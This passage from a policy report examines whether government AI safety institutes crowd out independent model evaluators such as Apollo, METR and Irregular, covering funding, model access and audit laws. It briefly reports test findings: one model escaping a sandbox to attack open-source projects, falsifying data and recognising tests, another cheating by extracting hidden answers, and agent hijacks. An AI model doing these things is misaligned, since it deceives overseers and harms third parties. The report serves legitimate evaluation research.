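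Selling both tests and monitors gives Apollo two conflicts of interest. It has a reason to be lenient because it needs AI companies to keep giving it access to their models, and a reason to exaggerate because Watcher sells better if people think coding agents are unsafe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need financial independence because an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Income from Watcher could reduce this worry, since Apollo would still have its other customers if a developer dropped it as a tester.

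In May 2026 Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. It also planned an office in Washington because American officials had become more interested in its work. In San Francisco, Apollo competes less for staff with AISI, which recruits mainly in Britain, but it has to compete with the AI companies there. Apollo says in its job advert that a shortage of staff is its main obstacle in monitoring, and that applicants don't need a background in AI safety. It can therefore hire for much of this work from the whole software industry, which is so large that AISI's hiring makes little difference.

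### Did free testing push Apollo into products?

Some evidence is consistent with the idea that government testing hurt the market for independent evaluations. Apollo's seed money is for products, while donors still support part of its research. If testing were a good business, investors would presumably have wanted to pay for more of it. In May 2026 Apollo also said that evaluations had become its second research priority, behind studying why scheming arises.

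The Frontier Model Forum says in a report that outside testing may be especially useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers lack data or expertise. State institutes have an advantage over private evaluators in classified work, so developers may turn to the institutes first.

But Apollo gave a scientific reason for changing its priorities. It said that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, and that models are getting better at recognising that someone is overseeing them. A free test from AISI would not have caused either problem. Apollo also argued in September 2026 that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development.

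The timing doesn't fit crowding out well either. Apollo was considering a for-profit form before AISI existed, and it was still preparing to operate as a nonprofit after AISI had been testing models for free for a year. It changed course during 2025, as companies began to use coding agents widely. Hobbhahn wrote that the incentives had changed quickly since late 2024 because researchers could now observe early forms of scheming and similar failures in real models. State testing could still have had a delayed effect, for example if developers took a year to decide that they no longer needed to pay for tests.

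The small number of frontier developers may be a better explanation. At the end of 2024 Apollo named five that it worked with. Suppose each released six models a year and paid Apollo $300,000 to test every one. Apollo would earn $9 million a year, enough to employ nearly 40 people at about $235,000 each. That would be a good income for a nonprofit, but most venture investors hope for companies worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Monitoring software could bring in the same amount from 180 customers paying $50,000 a year, and it has many thousands of possible customers. These prices are invented, but investors would probably prefer the software even if no government tested models.

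There is also evidence that developers wanted things from Apollo that free government tests didn't replace. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming that the company developed with Apollo and an early method it tried for training models to scheme less. In July 2026 Apollo published the results of attacking the system that decides which actions Claude Code may take without asking, and in September it did similar work on OpenAI's system for Codex. Two months later OpenAI agreed to have a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

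All of this happened while AISI's tests were available for free, so these developers evidently did not see AISI as a full substitute for Apollo. It is weaker evidence that they would pay for Apollo's work, because Apollo hasn't published what it charged for any of these projects, or whether it charged at all. Its statement about growing demand also came in the announcement of its new investors, when it had strong reason to sound optimistic. Free state testing may have lowered what Apollo could charge for a test, but it probably wasn't the main reason Apollo became a company.

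Apollo doesn't seem to have blamed government testing. While Britain was planning AISI, Apollo published *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). In comments to NIST, the American standards agency, it recommended that a government agency monitor how well evaluations prevent harm. Hobbhahn comes closest to the subject when he calls Inspect, AISI's free testing software, a great tool that a for-profit company could also have built, but he doesn't complain that AISI built it first.

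Apollo's investors do not appear to have written publicly about state testing. Their silence and Apollo's prove little, because AISI has been a customer of Apollo's and a company seeking investment would be unlikely to draw attention to a free competitor.

### Other evaluators that grew as companies

Two other commercial evaluators have published more about their growth. Vals AI, an American company, measures how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, wrote in *Series A* (2026) that the company raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. He also wrote that revenue was already eight times the total for 2025, but did not give the amount. CNBC reports that its staff grew from eight to roughly 30 during 2026.

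Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests models' hacking ability. Under its former name, Pattern Labs, it won two AISI contracts in 2024 worth about £750,000 together. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million and was earning millions a year (Irregular, 2025). A year later it had 50 employees and was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*.

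| Company | Main business | Staff | Investment | Known government customer or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitoring coding agents, tests for scheming | About 20 at the end of 2024 | Seed round announced January 2026, amount unpublished | AISI |
| Vals AI | Tests of professional work | About 30 in 2026 | $40 million in August 2026 | US Department of Commerce |
| Irregular | Tests of hacking ability | 50 in September 2026 | $80 million in September 2025 | AISI |

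Irregular is the strongest counterexample to the claim that free government testing destroys the market. AISI tests hacking ability for free, so it should have hurt Irregular more than Apollo, whose speciality is further from the core of AISI's work. Instead, Irregular sold tests to AISI and kept selling them to developers.

Having AISI as a customer also seems to have helped Irregular's reputation. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions the British government as a partner. *Partnering with Irregular* (2025), by its investor Sequoia Capital, cites the British government's and Anthropic's use of Irregular's SOLVE framework as a sign of its quality. AISI's payments were tiny compared with the $80 million, but a young company can use a government customer to persuade others that it is competent.

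Irregular's growth doesn't show that its tests are good, because customers in a market with few suppliers may not be able to go elsewhere. Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had got out of Irregular's test environment and onto the internet. Irregular accepted part of the blame, and its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the bad publicity had not hurt the business.

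Investors in Vals AI don't seem to see governments as rivals. In *Investing in Vals*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the company to credit rating agencies, company auditors and product safety laboratories, and don't mention government testing. The comparison with rating agencies is less reassuring than they intend, since those agencies earn much of their money from the companies whose debt they rate. Krishnan says governments need to learn to measure advanced models, and that Vals has helped the US Department of Commerce.

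Most of Vals AI's work doesn't overlap with that of state institutes, which have little reason to test whether a model can build a bank's spreadsheet. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than Irregular's about the effect of competition from free tests. But in August 2026 Vals released a test of hacking ability, developed with academics, and so chose to enter a field where AISI and private companies were already testing models. Vals and Irregular also both survived, and an evaluator that never opened because AISI was already doing the work for free would not appear in these figures.

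## Access to unreleased models, 2024 to 2026

An independent evaluator can have staff, money and willing customers and still be unable to work because no developer will give it access to an unreleased model. If developers can give only a limited amount of access, each government institute they let in leaves less for independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo or Irregular.

### Who tested which model

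Developers often name their outside testers in system cards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's own evaluations. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the lengths of testing periods from system cards and evaluators' reports, and checked some entries by hand. The table combines these records with statements by companies and ministers. "Autonomy" is what a model can do on its own, and "alignment" is whether it behaves as its developers intend. "None traced" means that these records name no tester, though someone may still have tested the model.

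| Model | Release | State institutes | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | AISI and the US institute: biology, hacking, software | METR: autonomy, perhaps only after release |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | AISI and the US institute: biology, hacking, software | Apollo: scheming; METR: autonomy |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | AISI: safeguards against biological misuse | METR: autonomy, three weeks |
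| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI: alignment, under a week | Apollo: alignment, under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI: alignment, three working days; CAISI: one week | Apollo: alignment, under 12 days; Andon Labs: alignment |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | CAISI: biology, hacking; AISI: hacking | SecureBio: biology, eight days; Irregular: hacking |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | AISI | METR: automation of AI research |
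| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | None traced | METR: autonomy |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | AISI: hacking | None traced |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026, limited | US bodies only | None traced |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | AISI: alignment | Apollo: alignment, three days; Gray Swan: hidden malicious instructions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | None traced | METR: autonomy |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026, limited | AISI, confirmed in October | None traced |

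In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister says that AISI had early access to Fable and Mythos. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that AISI tested Opus 5. In seven of the 13 cases, a state institute and an independent evaluator both had the model before its general release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be an eighth if METR had access before the release, but METR published its results three months after it.

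Developers also accepted several tests of the same risk. Anthropic reported that AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, all examined the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI reported that CAISI, AISI and Irregular all tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability. The developer in the earlier arithmetic dropped its private test when a free state test covered the same risk. Anthropic and OpenAI kept both kinds of test, either because the independent test cost them much less than it cost that developer or because they valued a second opinion more. They haven't published what they paid.

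Two tests of the same risk can also find different problems. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open. Astra sometimes left the exercise and attacked open-source software projects, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If OpenAI had cancelled either test, it would have missed one of these results.

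### Whether independent testing fell

Developers differ in how many testers they name, so the average number per card is a poor guide to whether independent evaluators lost access as AISI grew. METR's list is more consistent, with one report on work with developers in 2023, three in 2024, six in 2025, and two in 2026 up to early November.

AISI was also growing while METR's count rose to six, so the drop in 2026 may not be due to crowding out. The list is also incomplete, since it omits METR's tests of how far Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could automate AI research, which Anthropic cites in the models' system card.

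The list separately counts other work METR did in 2026, including its assessment of four companies. METR also reviewed Anthropic's own report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, and METR (2026) published its review five weeks after the model's release. Access to a document isn't rival, because AISI can read a copy without reducing METR's access.

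Model cards leave out some testers. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers complained that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no substantive detail about outside tests, and that Google would not confirm whether AISI had taken part. Google then told Fortune that AISI and other third parties had tested the model (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). In 2024 Google had described the outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro only as "external testing groups." By December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) was naming Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3. The increase in named testers may only mean that Google has started to name them, not that it has gained new ones.

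### Sharing a connection

Outside testers usually reach an unreleased model through a connection with a rate limit, which caps how much text the model processes each minute. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had to share a connection and that the limit kept them from running large or thorough tests before release.

Suppose the connection is limited to two million tokens a minute and an evaluator's tests need five billion. An evaluator with sole use of the connection would finish in about 42 hours. If three testers with equal needs share it, each would need 125 hours and would complete about 58 per cent of its tests in a three-day window. If a government institute joins as a fourth tester, that falls to 43 per cent. A government institute with a separate connection would not slow the others.

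Developers decide how much access evaluators get. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, five billion tokens cost $50,000, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. Spare computing capacity may be scarce just before a launch, though. OpenAI gave Apollo high-throughput access to Astra for two days even though AISI was also testing the model before release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short testing periods and limited connections both result from companies giving access voluntarily. If he is right, asking AISI to test less would not help independent evaluators much.

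### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that developers now give them days with a model where they used to get weeks. Known access periods have always varied a lot. METR had six days with o1-preview, an early version of o1, in 2024. In 2025 it had seven days with GPT-4.5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for testing most of the serious risks it covers. Among the known access periods for METR, Apollo and AISI, only METR's for GPT-5 comes close. OpenAI first gave METR a version of the model exactly 20 working days before release, and METR spent three weeks evaluating it.

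AISI's access periods aren't longer than METR's or Apollo's, as they should be if developers were giving state institutes the time that independent evaluators used to have. AISI and Apollo both had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, while Apollo received its first version of that model 12 days before the release but says its actual testing time was shorter. This is weak evidence, because most of METR's known access periods come from OpenAI and most of AISI's from Anthropic.

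AISI has also run out of time to test a model. It found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not test the final version properly before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Developers' hurry to release models explains this better than competition between testers, since it affects state and independent testers alike.

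Short testing periods can still create competition, because a developer that allows a week must host all its testers at once, with the same engineers answering everyone's questions, instead of one after another as it could over a month. Axios also reports that some evaluators want outside testing during training, which would spread the work over a longer time.

Lack of time also makes the results less useful. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. In its three days with Astra, Apollo found that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of runs at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Because of that awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of bad behaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

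### Developers' staff and secrets

Some of a developer's work in hosting testers does not increase with the number of testers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide that it had written for outside assessors in general, and it could send the same guide to AISI or Apollo with no extra work.

Other work for the developer grows with each tester. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve the published text. It had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same terms. A developer with few lawyers available for such reviews might limit the number of testers for this reason alone. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation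 as formal oversight.

A developer can reduce the load by moving some testing to after release. In 2025, CAISI used early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, worked, then attacked it once it was public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. Testing after release avoids competition for early access, but it leaves users exposed until someone finds the flaws.

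Developers also trust some testers more than others. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning but did not give Apollo that access. Apollo therefore had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it later examined whether Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did. METR and Apollo are both independent evaluators, so a preference for governments does not explain why OpenAI treated them differently.

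Even with this access, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated on METR's tests more than any other public model METR had tried on the same testing software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it threw out those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. More testing time might have helped METR build better tasks, but a faster connection would not have solved this problem.

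State institutes have a clearer advantage in tests that need secret knowledge. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* claims that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. A private evaluator can buy some of this knowledge, but at a high price. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a hard new hacking test would need unpublished software flaws. He said each would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with ten such flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model. A state institute may be able to get them from its country's intelligence agencies.

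Governments can also use secrecy to exclude people directly. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. An order like this could stop work at Apollo's London office and by any foreign staff at METR. Britain can ask Washington for an exception for AISI, but a company the size of Apollo has much less chance of getting one. Such orders are probably the most serious way governments could reduce independent access, and they do not depend on how much testing state institutes do.

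### AISI loses a model in September 2026

Until September, AISI had unusually good access for a foreign government body. According to The New York Times, in April it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations but not to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American bodies had access and that this was the first major model AISI had missed before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Later that month Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Limiting the release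 to American organisations does not fully explain AISI's exclusion, since Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let AISI test it, as Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, discussed Mythos 5.1 in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had written to him on 7 September to complain that AISI had not answered a meeting request for almost two months (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention access to models.

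According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete said in his letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model," and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps," which is a narrower claim than saying it tests every important model.

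On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. AISI had tested Astra weeks earlier, so either American agencies had already finished testing it or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

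On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Opus 5.5 the same day. It is unclear whether AISI had access to any of these models before release. An AISI spokesperson told ITPro that the institute continued to work closely with both companies, but did not name the models it had tested.

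On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon." The Indian Express noted that he did not name all the others, and his statement does not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Google had released Argon only to vetted security experts on 30 September, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, and AISI may have begun testing it before or after that. In the same speech Narayan said the government had worked for weeks with the US and the developers "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also warned that a country dependent on someone else's technology cannot assume that any arrangement is permanent.

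### What METR's access in September shows

The events of September seem to be weak evidence on crowding out, although AISI lost access to a model while METR kept testing. If AISI's access came at METR's expense, METR should have gained when AISI lost it. METR did test Opus 5.5, but it had already tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so this was nothing new. AISI may also have tested Opus 5.5. Even if it did not, American agencies presumably did, so the model would still have had a government tester.

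It would be better to compare the days of access, rate limits and engineering help METR received for models AISI also had with what it received for models AISI did not have. Even a clear difference could have other causes. If METR had one week with a model in June and two weeks with another in September, Anthropic might have finished the second one further ahead of its release.

The episode does show that METR can get access to models without AISI's help. METR gained access to Opus 5.5 during a month when AISI's standing with Anthropic was at its lowest. The episode also shows that neither a large budget nor long-standing arrangements with developers guarantee a state institute's access.

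More worryingly, independent evaluators may not have had access to Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic had offered it only to selected American organisations, so Apollo's London staff were presumably excluded along with AISI. METR, an American nonprofit, could have been eligible, but its list of evaluations does not include Mythos 5.1. If AISI's absence freed a place for an independent tester, Anthropic does not seem to have filled it. Anthropic was still open to some outside scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI.

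METR could not easily have taken AISI's place in any case, because the two mostly test for different risks.

The American review could affect independent evaluators more if it becomes permanent. Suppose a developer finishes a model 14 days before launch and American agencies need seven days to review it. Under the reported request, AISI would have seven days to test the model instead of 14, while METR could start at once. If the White House extended the request to all foreign testers, Apollo would also lose seven days unless its San Francisco staff did the work instead of its London office.

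## The United States: a smaller institute and a private audit market

American agencies have lately tried to see new models before Britain's AISI does. But CAISI, the American institute, has a yearly allocation about one-eighth the size of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If state institutes crowd out independent evaluators, American evaluators should have done better than British ones.

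### Ten million dollars a year

The Biden administration announced the American institute in November 2023 and set it up in February 2024. The institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In fiscal 2026, that was less than a fifth of the $55 million Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, for AI research, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026.

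CAISI does not appear to have published its staff numbers, but its budget roughly limits how many people it can employ. The think tank assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, and adds about 30 per cent for outside contracts, computing and other costs. The table applies those assumptions to each year's funding.

| Fiscal year | Money for CAISI | People it could pay for |
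|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | 22 |
| 2025 | About $15 million, with the loan | 33 |
| 2026 | About $15 million, with the loan | 33 |
| 2027, White House request | $27 million | 59 |
| The think tank's estimate of what CAISI needs | $84 million a year | 185 |

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI's actual headcount could be higher if other agencies lent it people, or lower if it spent more on computing. In November 2026, a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported its allocation as $10 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs nearly $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.

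The think tank's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025 and almost equal to AISI's ceiling of £145,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, so CAISI is unlikely to have hired many people away from METR by paying more.

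CAISI has also been an unstable place to work. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its name and directed it towards national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The government fired a new director within days of hiring him in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Other staff have left too, but the Associated Press does not say where they went.

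The early hires are easier to trace. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight names the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and Paul Christiano, whom she describes as a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano had left OpenAI several years earlier and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR was already a separate organisation when he joined the institute in 2024, so it did not lose an employee. But the government did recruit the founder of a small nonprofit in a neighbouring field, which is a more serious loss than that of an engineer.

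Knight went in the opposite direction. She joined the institute early as a senior policy adviser, and by June 2025 she led safety and evaluation work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model tests. Two moves, hers and Christiano's, are too few to estimate a rate, but departures like hers could replace some of the staff that private testers lose to government.

Knight argues for a state institute on the grounds that many independent researchers can't afford the computing that thorough tests need, while the government has plenty of money. That was a weak argument for an institute with CAISI's budget, because METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, nearly as much as the American institute received. By contrast, AISI's present budget is more than thirty times what Apollo seems to have spent in 2024.

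### Scale AI as the government's tester

The American institute tried early on to get private companies to do some of the testing. In February 2025 it agreed with Scale AI that the two would write tests together and Scale would run them for any developer that asked. A developer could test its model once and choose whether to send the results to the American institute and its counterparts in other countries. If hosting each tester costs $50,000 in staff time, a developer that would otherwise have hosted three institutes saves $100,000 by testing once.

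Scale AI argued that private testing would save governments the expense of their own laboratories, and that those laboratories would probably not keep up with demand. Scale had an obvious interest in saying this. The argument is fairly strong for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the subjects Scale mentioned. The Institute for Progress also thinks industry tests general ability well, and even its $84 million plan assigns few people to that testing. But the argument is weaker for weapons, where testers may need classified information.

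Scale promised details for interested companies within weeks, but no developer appears to have said publicly that it used the route. The traceable lists of outside testers for major models in 2025 and 2026 include METR, Apollo and Irregular, but not Scale. OpenAI and Anthropic already had direct agreements with the institute, so they could get government tests without going through a private company. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale, which gave Meta's competitors a good reason not to show Scale their unreleased models.

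If the agreement had worked, it would have been an example of crowding in, because the government's name would have brought customers to a private tester at almost no public cost. The government also still had to test models itself.

### The state returns in 2026

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

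METR lists 11 reports on its work with developers between 2024 and early November 2026. This count isn't equivalent to CAISI's, because CAISI's evaluations include tests after release and some may have been brief. But the two counts suggest that a small state institute can take up a lot of developers' time, so the United States is a poor example of a country where the state has left model access to others.

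On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners." The order rules out any compulsory licence and gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role.

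Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft less than two weeks before. The only substantive difference was that the draft gave the government 90 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Companies reportedly feared that the 90-day window would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries' testers (The Washington Times, 2026). The September request to hold models back from AISI raised the problem of sharing with allied testers anyway.

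The order could also delay independent evaluators' access to models. It does not define trusted partners, though it links them to protecting critical infrastructure, which suggests banks and power companies more than testers. If a developer counted METR as a trusted partner, finished a model 40 days before launch and gave the government the full 30, METR would have ten days left. There is little sign of such delays so far. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, after the deadline for the new framework had passed.

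The order also told the government's personnel office to expand a hiring scheme for cyber security specialists, which adds to the competition for people who can write hacking tests. It asked the budget office to look for grants that could go to developers of AI tools for finding software flaws. Companies such as Irregular might be able to win these, but the grants would pay for defensive tools, not tests of frontier models.

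CAISI has meanwhile become less useful to the public. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the institute more money.

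An unpublished state test is a weaker substitute for a private test than a published state test is. Developers buy outside tests both to find faults and to reassure customers, and a secret result cannot reassure customers. If reassurance made up half of the $500,000 that a test was worth to the developer in the earlier example, a private test would still be worth $250,000 for reassurance after a secret state test. That is less than its $350,000 price, but adding the $100,000 that a second opinion was worth would just cover it.

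Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, has the opposite worry. If companies hire external evaluators, he asked the Associated Press, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" Private testing might then crowd out government testing, especially in the United States, where legislators are looking for reasons not to spend more.

### Private auditors by law

While the federal institute stayed small, Illinois created a market for private auditors through a law, SB 315. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal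 controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit report must describe any failure to comply (DLA Piper, 2026).

Illinois also gives these auditors a legal basis for seeing a developer's private documents, which METR and Apollo have never had in the United States. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must supply whatever the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published material. But the developer chooses its auditor, and can choose one it expects to be lenient. The law screens auditors for conflicts of interest and requires reports to be published, which should limit this somewhat.

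The audits will bring in modest revenue. If eight developers qualify and each pays $1 million a year (both numbers are guesses), auditors would earn $8 million a year, nearly as much as Congress gives CAISI. That would employ about 34 people at $235,000 each.

It is less clear that evaluators will get the work. Auditing whether a company has followed its own safety framework is different from testing whether its model can hack into a bank. The law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which large accounting firms know well, but it also requires expertise in frontier model safety. Apollo sells other services to developers, and the conflict-of-interest rules might exclude it from auditing those customers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it would have to change its rule or audit for free. The most likely result may be that accounting firms win the contracts and hire testers,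 which would raise demand for the kind of people METR and Apollo employ without enlarging either organization.

The delay until 2028 helps because it gives auditors about 18 months to train people before the work begins, so more of the 34 new staff can be newcomers. If the audits had begun at once, most of the staff would have come from existing employers.

California has considered other ways to build the market. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. The scheme resembled the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and would have created demand by offering a benefit instead of imposing a duty. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. It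 would have helped buyers tell competent auditors from poor ones, but would not have required anyone to buy an audit. As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Federal politicians have also favoured private auditors. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord includes the statement that "it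 may make sense to codify these steps" later.

The accord could bring evaluators more suitable work than the Illinois law, because under the accord an outsider has to judge whether a company's monitoring and safeguards work. METR did something similar for four developers in its Frontier Risk Report. But the government appoints no auditor and sets no testing method, and the companies will agree on standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. The accord may also have added little demand, as Anthropic had promised one outside institute wide access three weeks earlier.

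A federal law might require more audits. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November 2026 to require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so Illinois could probably keep its audits. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

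### Did American evaluators grow faster?

The best-known evaluator in each country gives a crude comparison. AISI's budget appears in dollars at the rate used for its salaries.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| State institute's yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | About $89 million |
| Best-known evaluator | METR | Apollo Research |
| Evaluator's staff in 2024 | About 22 to 28 | About 20 at the end of the year |
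| Evaluator's staff in 2026 | About 35, and fewer than 50 by October | 15 to 20, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate |

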